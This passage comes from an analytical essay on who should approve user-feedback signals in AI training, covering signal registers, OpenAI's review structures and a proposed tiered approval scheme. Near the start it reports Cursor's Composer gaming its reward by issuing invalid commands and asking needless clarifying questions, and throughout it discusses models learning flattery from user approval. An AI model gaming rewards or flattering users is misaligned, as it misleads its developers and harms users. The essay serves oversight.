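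The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit to users was mainly fewer interruptions, as expected from a reward that penalises rejected suggestions.

Composer writes and edits code on request, so its feedback is more varied than Tab's. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported an A/B test in which real-time training increased the share of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. Both measures reflect usefulness more closely than a click on "accept" does.

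Composer still learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Besides issuing invalid commands when it was likely to fail, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in real-time training but also easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will object. Each attempted hack in effect produces a bug report. This argument is persuasive for code that fails to run, though even Cursor needed monitoring to catch the needless questions. It is much weaker for a chat assistant, because a flattered user may not complain. Replacing user signals with simulated training does not remove the risk either, since Cursor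 reports unexpected reward hacking in the synthetic tasks it used for Composer 2.5.

An approver can't examine a new version of Composer every five hours, so approval has to cover the reward formula and the checks that stop a bad version. Both of Composer's hacks exploited details of the formula, such as which examples the formula left out, so any change to those details should require a new approval.

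### What a register entry contains

Each entry should cover one signal on one route, because the same signal can be harmless on one route and risky on another. Eight fields are enough: source, population, route, weight, owner, intended purpose, approval date and expiry date.

The people whose feedback trains a model are seldom the same group as the people who use it. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company's new policy of training on Copilot interactions covers individual accounts but not enterprise ones. Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026) reports that the data include outputs that users accepted or modified. A model that learns from these reactions may suit hobbyists better than the large companies that also pay for it.

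The route should include where the data ends up. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry at Cursor while SpaceX was acquiring the company. If a register names the models each signal may train and the companies that own those models, staff can check the actual data flows against it.

Only a direct reward has a reward weight, but every other route has an equivalent. For filtering, it is the number of responses per prompt and the share the pipeline keeps. For a choice among candidates, it is the number of candidates and whether the metric ranks them or only excludes some. For memory, it is how long the system keeps a user's reactions and how much those reactions can change its behaviour.

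Setting an expiry date for each signal ensures that it is reviewed again, since its meaning may have changed. Data from Meta's annotators suggest that such changes can happen quickly. A reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 predicted 72.5 per cent of annotators' choices in the September batch, but only 57.2 per cent in the October batch. Guessing would have predicted 50 per cent.

Here is an invented entry for next-day return:

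| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The account sends a message 24 to 48 hours after its first message in the A/B test |
| Population | Adults with personal accounts; no business accounts |
| Route | Choice among candidates for the company's own chat model; no use in rewards, filtering or memory |
| Weight | Excludes a candidate whose return rate would fall in the bottom tenth of past candidates; does not rank the others; at most 10 candidates per release |
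| Owner | The head of product measurement, by name |
| Intended purpose | To catch candidates that people abandon because of errors or slow answers |
| Date of approval | 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or after three releases if that comes sooner |

With this entry on file, a team that wants to rank candidates by return rate has to ask for approval again. The stated purpose also gives the approver a reason to question whether the signal is needed, since the company could measure errors and slow answers directly.

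### Bug reports that need no approval

If every user complaint required an entry, staff would soon ignore the register. Whether a complaint needs one should depend on who decides what counts as a better answer. If staff can write down the fault and the correct behaviour, and test for both without asking whether users are pleased, the complaint only helps them find the fault and needs no entry. A signal needs approval when the users' reaction itself supplies the score, label or ranking.

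Meta's character model, for example, often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. The team collected failures from live traffic, trained on corrected examples and cut the failure rate on a hard test set from 75 to 1.5 per cent. Anyone who can recognise the two languages can check the result. The repair was routine, even though it used user data and changed the model.

Complaints about taste are different because they can conflict. Some developers told GitHub that next edit suggestions appeared too often, while others wanted more of them. GitHub made the model less eager in its May 2025 release. That may have been the right choice for most people, but it settled a disagreement between users, so it should have an entry in the list.

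Complaints about refusals are the hardest to classify. Some refusals are mistakes, but users also dislike justified ones, and they seldom report an answer for agreeing with them too readily. Many individually reasonable repairs could therefore push a model in the same direction as rewarding it for users' approval. To guard against this, a company can check each disputed refusal against its written policy before using it in training, and keep a simple log of repairs so the approver can look for a pattern. An automatic pipeline that turns every thumbs-down into a training example should need an entry from the start, because nobody has stated what was wrong with the answer.

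Usage dashboards need no entry in the register while staff only read them. They become a route when staff consider them in choosing between candidate models, which can happen without anyone planning it. If each release record lists the figures those staff saw, the approver can compare the list with the register and find any signals missing from it.

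## What developers disclose about who decides

An approval date in a signal register implies that someone had the authority to approve the signal, but outsiders can rarely tell who. AI developers publish a fair amount about the feedback they may train on, less about who can stop a release, and least about who must consent before a new signal enters training. OpenAI's process is the easiest to examine because the company has had to explain itself publicly since the GPT-4o rollback and its employees have talked to reporters.

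### Which signals may train a model

Companies usually explain on their privacy pages which feedback they may train on. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Another version of the page, on OpenAI's help site, adds that if someone who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.

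Under OpenAI's policy, a thumbs rating therefore both records a judgment of one answer and makes the surrounding conversation available as training text. A register should list these as separate routes, because a company could remove thumbs ratings from the reward and still train on the rated conversations.

Anthropic treats ratings in much the same way. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole conversation behind a thumbs rating for up to five years and may use the feedback to do research, study user behaviour and train models. It first removes the link to the user's ID, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but limits what Anthropic can learn from a rating. If someone approves of advice on Monday and complains in a new chat on Friday that it went wrong, Anthropic can't connect the two.

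Both companies describe what they may do, so it is unclear whether thumbs ratings currently have any weight in the reward. OpenAI's privacy page also doesn't mention implicit signals such as return visits. An OpenAI job advert that was online in September 2026, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, gives a better idea of how staff use these signals. The job is on the team that shapes what OpenAI's agents are like to work with. The person hired would "study explicit and implicit user signals" and find out which behaviours lead to trust, satisfaction, continued use and successful outcomes, and would also improve reward models.

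The advert doesn't establish that OpenAI trains on continued use, because studying it is different from rewarding it. But a researcher who finds that a certain tone brings people back can add that tone to the criteria a grader uses to score answers. The model would then learn indirectly from return visits even though no reward measured them, and a register that listed only the inputs to each reward would not show this influence.

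Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, has been much more specific. Its blog post accompanies a paper from March 2023, so it may not describe the current app. Chai then served over 70 million replies a day. Users asked for a different reply 14 million times a day, ended a conversation 6 million times, edited a reply 2.1 million times and gave 700,000 star ratings. Ratings, the only signal of the four in which users say how much they liked a reply, made up about 3 per cent of the total. Chai trained a reward model on these reactions and got the best results when the model learned to predict both requests for a different reply and ends of conversations.

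In production, the chat model wrote several replies to each message, and the reward model chose which one the user saw. User behaviour could therefore change the product without retraining the chat model. Chai reports that this method raised retention by more than 30 per cent, counting new users as retained if they sent a message on day 30. For faster tests, it used average conversation length, which is close to the training target. A system that avoids replies after which people leave will tend to produce longer conversations, whether or not they benefit anyone.

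Chai calls retention its "north star metric" and discloses the exact signals it uses and how they feed into training, so an approver can see all of this even if they dislike the goal. Meta's papers on heart reactions and on its AI characters define their signals about as precisely. Engineers wrote these accounts for other engineers, which may be why they contain details that privacy pages leave out.

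### Who approves the rules for behaviour

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure for approving changes to the Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications comment on it. OpenAI says it involves so many people because nobody can keep all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head. It also says consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. It doesn't say which of these groups could block a change the others wanted.

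The procedure covers what OpenAI wants its models to do, but not how it trains them. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and avoids tying it to training recipes, which may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. That is sensible for a public document, but it means a team can add a reward based on user approval without proposing a change to the Spec, and so without needing the consent of the people who approve such changes.

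One commitment in the Spec concerns the aims of training. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But a team that wants to reward return visits will probably believe that those visits are beneficial, and the commitment includes no measurement that could prove the team wrong. An approver could make the commitment usable by requiring the team to state in advance what evidence would show that the extra use was not beneficial.

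OpenAI also says it treats training that accidentally teaches behaviour contrary to the Spec as "a serious bug". It then changes either the behaviour or the Spec so that the two agree. Changing the Spec is reasonable when a rule is badly written, but risky when the unwanted behaviour is popular. If users reward a kind of flattery that the Spec discourages, relaxing the rule would remove the conflict with the Spec but leave the flattery in place. The need for broad approval gives some protection against this.

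### Whether behaviour can block a release

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behaviour for each launch and to block launches over behavioural problems. It used "we" and did not say who would give the approval. It admitted that its review of general behaviour had been less formal than its review of the safety risks it already tracked.

OpenAI has since formalised part of that review. In 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*). Emotional reliance here means signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. In March 2026 the company released a set of tests covering as much of the Model Spec as possible, and said it assesses sycophancy separately.

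OpenAI described its safety evaluations in May 2025 as "blocking", so a bad result on emotional reliance can probably stop a release too. But the company did not say so when it announced the new tests, and it gave no pass mark. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. Any sensible pass mark would separate those two, but it would be hard to set one for candidates with similar scores. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.5 percentage points between two equally good models tested on separate samples of 1,000 conversations, and the clinicians who reviewed responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI has not named an approver, which matters because someone has to decide the close cases.

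In December 2025, OpenAI executives overruled employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 so that the company could improve it, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low reposted on his blog. The article shows that executives had the last word on timing, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because it does not connect the request with sycophancy or safety. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is better evidence of how OpenAI weighs model behaviour, since the company gave up a finished model that had regressed on safety.

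### Where the reviewers sit

In 2025, OpenAI also moved its Model Behavior team, whose vibe check had raised doubts about HH, into the larger Post Training group. TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) cites an August memo to staff, seen by TechCrunch, under which the team of roughly 14 researchers would report to Max Schwarzer, the head of post-training. OpenAI confirmed the change to TechCrunch, as Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* also notes. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, left it to start a new research group on interfaces.

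Since the merger, people who judge a model's tone can learn of a proposed reward while their colleagues are still designing it, when dropping it takes little work. But if they object, they are objecting to their own group's work, and their manager also answers for that group's results. In its job advert, OpenAI extends this integration to individual employees by inviting applicants to own projects "end to end", from noticing a flaw in behaviour through training and evaluation to launch. Someone who does all of that will understand the project well, but should not be the only person to judge whether it worked.

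A year later, OpenAI made a similar change for safety. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, wrote in July that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose role expanded to vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

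Chen and the critics are talking about different stages. Early involvement helps most before training, when a reviewer can still have a signal removed or limited. Independence matters most just before a launch, when the company has spent the money and may have announced a date. A company could have both by keeping some reviewers inside the training group and giving the final decision to someone outside it.

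The people in these posts have also changed. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that Sam Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in 2026 to concentrate on capital, supply chains and data centres. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names four people who had left by mid-August: the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, though OpenAI disputes this in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Staff turnover doesn't show that the reviews got worse, but when a company promises that "we" will approve behaviour without assigning the duty to a post, a new manager may not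 know that it is theirs.

### What the advisory council can decide

In October 2025, OpenAI appointed a council of outside specialists in psychology, psychiatry, public health and human-computer interaction to advise it on well-being. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the council will also ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI writes, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council can't approve a feedback signal or block a release.

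Some members of OpenAI's Expert Council on well-being helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents whose child may be in distress. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named eight members at the launch. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six, and Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were no longer among them.

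A dispute over erotic chats tested the council's influence. Within hours of the council's launch, Altman announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow them. In January 2026 the council's members unanimously opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The company had already told the council that it would go ahead despite its concerns.

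In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely but said it was still coming. It mainly cited other products, along with internal concerns and technical problems. The council's opposition may have contributed to those concerns, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. If OpenAI asked for the council's view only after deciding, the council had little chance to change the plan.

The council could be more useful in defining "non-beneficial time-on-site", which the Model Spec leaves open. OpenAI has asked the council's members to help define healthy use. If they wrote a definition, an approver inside the company could check a proposed signal against it, even though the council has no vote.

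### Engagement targets after the rollback

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it wants people to use ChatGPT well and that holding their attention is not the goal. It says it cares more about whether users accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also says it has "changed how we use feedback" since the rollback and is working on ways to measure long-term usefulness.

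OpenAI tracks how often people come back and treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the same explanation, and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". The argument has some merit, since people abandon tools that fail them. But HH also brought test users back more often, so the company needs other evidence to tell a more useful model from a more flattering one.

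In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI had declared an earlier code orange that spring to deal with sycophancy.

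A target for daily users gives everyone who chooses between candidate models a reason to prefer the one with more return visits. The target is not itself a reward in training, and staff can also pursue it by making ChatGPT faster, adding features or advertising. The deadline, less than three months away, also favoured changes with quick effects. Flattery works at once, while the harm from bad advice may take months to appear.

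The "code red" memo followed on 1 December 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported the next day that Altman had asked staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT, but had not specified exactly which fixes should come first. Schechner and colleagues quote him asking for "better use of user signals", and the full article adds his example of success, OpenAI being at the top of leaderboards such as LM Arena. He also wanted ChatGPT to rely more on personalisation.

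"Better use" could mean giving user feedback more weight, cleaning the data, or separating a thumbs-up for accuracy from one for warmth. The example makes the first reading more likely, because LM Arena ranks models by which answers visitors prefer. Schechner and colleagues understood the memo as a call to rely more on one-click feedback, and they report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of doing so. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with "expert review, multiple safety systems, and extensive testing" so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming too agreeable, but she did not say who decides when the balance is right.

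The Information made the most direct claim about training when it reported signs that growth targets were influencing OpenAI's research team. According to The Decoder's summary in *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, engagement metrics were reportedly taking precedence in post-training, although OpenAI is supposed to keep research separate from the rest of the company. Some employees objected to what The Decoder calls "engagement farming". The Decoder cites ChatGPT's tendency to end answers with several follow-up suggestions as a visible result.

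This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model could offer follow-up suggestions because it learned to from annotators who find them helpful, or because of an instruction in the system prompt. The summary also leaves unclear whether engagement was used as a reward, used to choose between finished models, or only discussed in meetings. The Decoder mentions that about 630 of OpenAI's 3,000 employees had worked at Meta, which may help explain the culture but doesn't show what rewards were used in training.

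Even so, the reports describe pressure in the same direction. Since the rollback, the head of ChatGPT has asked for more daily users, and the chief executive has asked for better use of user signals. Anyone at OpenAI who refused a new signal after December 2025 would have been resisting something the chief executive had already asked for.

### Disclosures compared

Anthropic's privacy page and Chai's blog post cover feedback signals but not their approval, so only OpenAI appears in the lower rows of the table.

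| Question | Developer | Status | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which signals may train the model? | OpenAI | Partly disclosed | Thumbs ratings and conversations; it tracks return visits but does not say whether it trains on them |
| | Anthropic | Partly disclosed | Thumbs ratings and, with permission, conversations; no reward weights |
| | Chai, 2023 | Disclosed | Retries, edits, star ratings and ends of conversations, with retention as the goal |
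| How much weight may user signals have? | OpenAI | Partly disclosed | The company says it limits their influence but gives no figure |
| Who approves a new signal? | OpenAI | Undisclosed | The approval process it describes covers the Model Spec |
| Can behaviour block a release? | OpenAI | Disclosed | Yes, under the promise of May 2025; no pass marks |
| Who makes that decision? | OpenAI | Undisclosed | "We"; no post or committee |
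| Can the advisory council block anything? | OpenAI | Disclosed | No, it only advises |

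## Choosing who approves a signal

A company that keeps a signal register still has to decide who must approve each new entry. The seven obvious candidates range from the head of post-training to the board of directors, and they differ in what they know and in what the company rewards them for. The table lists typical rewards, which may differ at a particular company.

| Candidate | Knows best | Usually rewarded for | How its approval could fail |
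|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training lead | How the signal would enter training, and at what weight | Higher scores for the next model | Accepts a signal because it raises a score based on the same kind of feedback |
| Head of product | What people use the assistant for and where they give up | Growth in users, retention and revenue | Takes any rise in use as proof of benefit |
| Model behaviour team | How the model comes across, and the written rules for its behaviour | A model that people like and that follows the rules | Has misgivings but no authority, or mistakes its own taste for the user's interest |
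| Safety committee | Severe harms and how to test for them | Few serious incidents | Passes anything below its threshold for severe harm |
| Privacy and legal staff | Which data the company may use, and for what | Few legal claims | Clear the data without considering what the model will learn from it |
| Ethics review board | Risks to people who take part in research | Sound, consistent reviews | Considers the participants and leaves out later users |
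| Chief executive or board of directors | The company's priorities, finances and commitments | Growth and the value of the company | Decides on a summary written by the people who want the signal |

The post-training lead's knowledge is the hardest to replace, but the lead's team also proposes the signal. Han and colleagues, who trained a Meta model on heart reactions, write that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes" and that they check its quality later by examining models built with it. That is a reasonable way to do research, but it means that the people who picked the signal also decide whether it worked.

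A safety committee can miss a problem because its staff are looking for a different one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A committee that relied on that team's findings would have had no reason to refuse a signal that rewarded emotional dependence.

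The chief executive can settle a dispute between departments but makes a poor first approver, because few people inside the company can challenge a chief executive's decision. The chief executive is better suited to hearing appeals.

### Why the owner of a metric should not decide alone

If a company judges someone's performance by a metric, that person should not be the only one who decides whether to train the model on it. Suppose the head of product has a target for daily users and receives a proposal to reward return visits. Training on return visits will probably increase them, either because the model becomes more useful or because it learns to end every answer with a teaser. The head of product meets the target in both cases, so even one acting in good faith has little reason to pay for a study that would tell them apart. Training on return visits also makes the target less informative,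 because a rise in visits is then weaker evidence of a better product.

The best evidence for separating the two roles comes from mortgage lending. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied about 75,000 applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent and paid risk managers a fixed salary. Loan officers could approve safer applications alone, but riskier ones needed a risk manager's consent. Berg compared loans on either side of this threshold and found that involving a risk manager cut the default rate by more than half.

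In two of the bank's rating classes, 5.26 per cent of loans for less than the property's value defaulted. Loans for more than the property's value looked riskier and needed a second approver, yet only 1.77 per cent of them defaulted. When the bank extended the second-approver requirement to more loans in May 2009, defaults fell sharply among the newly covered loans but not among the rest.

The risk managers still accepted about 80 per cent of the applications they saw. Refusals alone could have halved the default rate only if the refused 20 per cent contained 60 per cent of the loans that would have defaulted. Selection that good is possible but unlikely, so part of the effect may have come from loan officers who prepared their cases better, or held back weak ones, because they expected a check. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued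 against candidates for sainthood and whose presence alone kept the other side honest.

Berg's result is a good reason to give the second approver different incentives, but there is little reason to expect an effect of the same size in AI training. Risk managers can learn from a clear record of which mortgages defaulted within two years. Harm from a flattering model is much harder to count, and there seems to be no comparable study of training signals.

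### Objections to a separate reviewer

Separate reviewers usually know less than the people who designed the reward. This mattered little at the bank Berg studied. The risk managers never spoke to applicants and relied on documents collected by loan officers, yet their involvement helped just as much when the loan officer was experienced. The slides describe the devil's advocate as someone who "doesn't know more, but different incentives". But a reward formula is harder to read than a mortgage file. A reviewer who doesn't know to ask how widely the scores vary could approve a signal with a weight of 0.1 that ends up deciding most outcomes. At least one reviewer should have built reward models, preferably for another team.

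Review also takes time. The risk managers in Berg's study usually decided within one or two days, but they only had to read a file. A reviewer of a training signal may want to see the model trained with and without it. Han and colleagues needed one to two days on 256 processors for each round of reinforcement learning, so a comparison on that scale would delay a project by days rather than months, unless it also needed a live test. Control may also reduce people's effort. Berg cites experiments by Falk and Kosfeld in which people made less effort when they felt monitored, although his own results suggest that the benefits of control were larger at this bank.

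Managers can also overrule a reviewer, as OpenAI's did with its expert testers in April 2025. This is a reason to give reviewers more authority and to check that they use it. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from two US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve and the OCC), suggests looking for cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use, because of a review. An AI developer could similarly count the proposals that its reviewers have changed, delayed or refused. Counting only refusals would be misleading, because a team that expects scrutiny may drop its worst ideas before review.

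The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers will impose their own taste on users. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued over whether to let Replika, an app for creating AI friends, use the company's models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, was among those who thought it risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. A reviewer who dislikes warmth could reject signals that many people have good reasons to value.

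A company can reduce this risk by letting reviewers hold a signal back on unease alone, but only until the team has tested for the suspected problem. Unease should be enough for that delay because the testers' unease about HH was justified even though they had no figures. To reject a signal permanently, a reviewer should have to cite a written rule of behaviour or measured harm. Where users want different things, a setting may serve them better than a change to everyone's model. OpenAI, for example, now lets customers choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

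### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital they need, and a bad model can lose them a lot of money. The guiding principle of the 2011 guidance was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Reviewers were generally supposed to have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. They also needed explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings to more senior people.

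The supervisors reasoned that a manager who uses a model is less likely to question favourable results, and may conclude from them that the model carries little risk. They therefore wanted banks to seek criticism from outside the business line that used the model. The same reasoning applies directly to a head of product.

On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced that text with new guidance, issued as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge and still expect reviewers to have expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. But they are less strict about how a bank organises its reviews, and write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review instead. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They also excluded generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new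 and fast-moving, though KPMG (2026) noted that the agencies planned to request information about both.

An AI developer can therefore borrow from the bank guidance but can't cite it as a standard for chatbots. A more basic problem is that the Federal Reserve now defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A signal that makes a chatbot more flattering and more popular may have no such consequences for its developer for years. Unless the company redefines the risk as harm to users, its independent experts will be checking for financial harm instead.

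The agencies' method for deciding how closely to examine a model is easier to apply to feedback signals. They consider the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the business it affects. For a feedback signal, exposure would cover the reward weight and the number of people who will use the AI model. Reviewers would also consider whether the signal is meant to find faulty answers or to bring people back. The agencies also recommend assessing the combined risk of models, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. Similarly, several rewards in one training run may all depend on users' approval.

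### Ethics review after Facebook's emotional contagion study

Facebook built its review process after a scandal over a study published in 2014. Researchers had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without their knowledge to see whether emotions spread between people (*Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*). Some of the researchers were at Cornell University, but its ethics board decided that the study was outside its remit because Facebook had carried it out for internal purposes (*Researching Mental Health Disorders in the Era of Social Media* quotes the decision). In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer, then the company's chief technology officer, conceded that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the study. He announced a panel to review research on particular groups or on deeply personal matters such as emotions.

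*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes the process two years later. Every study went first to a research lead, a specialist trained in research ethics, who could quickly clear ordinary product tests such as changing a button's colour. Sensitive studies went to a group of five with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. All five had to agree that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the possible harms before a study could begin.

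Any one of Facebook's five reviewers could stop a sensitive case, which is more power than the bank guidance requires. Their independence is less certain, because Schroepfer's panel came from the company's own research, engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams, and neither he nor Jackman explains how Facebook kept the reviewers' careers separate from the success of its products. Bank reviewers also follow a model from development into use, while Facebook's reviewers decided whether a study could start.

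### What Meta's compliance board approved

According to Han and colleagues, Meta's internal research compliance board approved the company's experiment with heart reactions and determined that it posed minimal risk. The team analysed users' interactions in de-identified form under the platform's terms of service. The risk judgment is easy to defend as far as data handling is concerned, because counting hearts on anonymous messages has little effect on the people who left the hearts.

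But the team also trained models on the hearts and tried them on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. At the higher of the two weights, users left 28 per cent more hearts, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent and it sometimes said goodbye for no reason. If Meta released such a model, these changes would affect everyone who used it, including people whose data the team had never seen. The board may have considered this, but its finding of "minimal risk" is too general to show whether it did.

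Under federal rules, conventional ethics boards in the United States should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" (quoted in Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). These rules generally don't cover private companies' internal studies, but a company that models its board on a university's may copy this limit.

Approving research on users is therefore a different decision from approving what a model will learn. Research approval concerns the people in a study and ends when the study does, while training approval concerns everyone who will use the model for as long as the company keeps building on it. A project using anonymous heart reactions could be approved as research but rejected for training. Reading people's conversations about their illnesses to find factual errors could be rejected as research because it is intrusive, even though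 the corrections could only improve the model.

Stanford University has tried a board with a wider remit, the Ethics and Society Review, which considers harm to society. Researchers had to complete the review before they could receive grants from a large AI programme. They had to name the main risks, state principles for reducing them and show how those principles shaped the design. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58 per cent of the researchers surveyed said it had influenced their project. These are self-reports, so they don't show that the projects did less harm.

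The Stanford panel also sent questions back, putting all of the large proposals and 29 per cent of the small ones through at least one further round. This exchange helps prevent the tick-box mentality that *Beyond Research Ethics* associates with reviews based on applications written in advance. The panel's link to funding is also worth copying. An AI developer could withhold computing time for a training run until the approvers agree, which would make it hard for a team to start without them.

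### A proposed tiered design

The following design is a proposal, not a description of any company's practice. In addition to the approvals in the table, privacy and legal staff would have to clear the data at every tier, and an ethics board would still review research on users.

| Tier | Proposals | Who must agree | Who may overrule a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | Renewal of a signal from tier 1 or 2 with the same definition, route, weight and users | Post-training lead | Nobody; the team may resubmit at tier 2 |
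| 2. New or heavier | A new signal or route, a higher weight, different users or a changed definition | Post-training lead and an independent behaviour reviewer, jointly | Chief executive |
| 3. Retention and emotion | Return visits, session length, continued conversation, hearts and other signs of attachment, on any route | Panel of five with a veto | Board of directors |

The tier 2 behaviour reviewer and the post-training lead should report to different executives, and the reviewer's pay should not depend on the metric in question. At OpenAI, where the Model Behavior team is now part of Post Training, the reviewer would have to come from outside Post Training.

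The tier 3 panel could include people from model behaviour, safety and user research, a clinical psychologist, and a member from outside the company. The heads of post-training and product would present the case but not vote. The company also has to decide how many objections are enough to refuse a signal. Suppose each member judges independently and objects to half of the harmful signals and a tenth of the good ones.

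| Objections needed to refuse | Harmful signals refused | Good signals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 81% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 1% |

The first row of the table is Facebook's rule that everyone must agree. Requiring two objections to block a signal seems better here, because the panel would still stop most harmful signals without losing nearly half of the good ones, as Facebook's rule would. Real panels would do worse than the table suggests, because members who read the same file tend to overlook the same things.

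Teams will be tempted to describe a proposal in a way that gets it a lower tier. Berg, Puri and Rocholl found in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* that loan officers paid by volume repeatedly tried to get applications over the bank's cut-off, and that loans with more attempts were more likely to default. For that reason, someone outside post-training should assign the tier from the first version of a proposal and keep every later version. The reviewers should also add up the weights of all rewards based on user approval. In the business-plan example, the flattering answer won once the weight passed about 0.14, so five such rewards at 0.03 each could change the outcome.

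Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, so someone must be able to overrule them. Whoever does so should give written reasons that answer each objection before training starts, and the register should include those reasons and the reviewers' reply. At tier 3, the chief executive could ask the directors to overrule the panel but could not do it alone, because a growth target puts the chief executive in the same position as the head of product. Directors care about growth too, so this is only a partial safeguard. A signal approved this way should expire after one release.

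Causal evidence supports only the separation of incentives, and it comes from one bank. Banks and Facebook both sort cases by risk, and Facebook also allows a veto over sensitive cases, but the supervisors and Facebook offer no measurements of how well either practice works. The voting rule, the limits on overruling and the one-release expiry are judgments, which a company should revise once it has a record of decisions.

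### One proposal at each tier

Suppose a company gives thumbs ratings a reward weight of 0.05, and the approval is about to expire. The post-training team asks to renew it. The lead checks that the button, the users and the formula haven't changed, then approves the renewal that day at tier 1.

Two months later, the team wants to double the weight because thumbs-downs have helped reduce broken answers. A higher weight belongs in tier 2. The behaviour reviewer asks for the ratings by topic and finds that people asking about code mostly mark down answers that don't work, while people asking about relationships often mark down answers that disagree with them. The lead and the reviewer settle on 0.10 for coding and leave everything else at 0.05.

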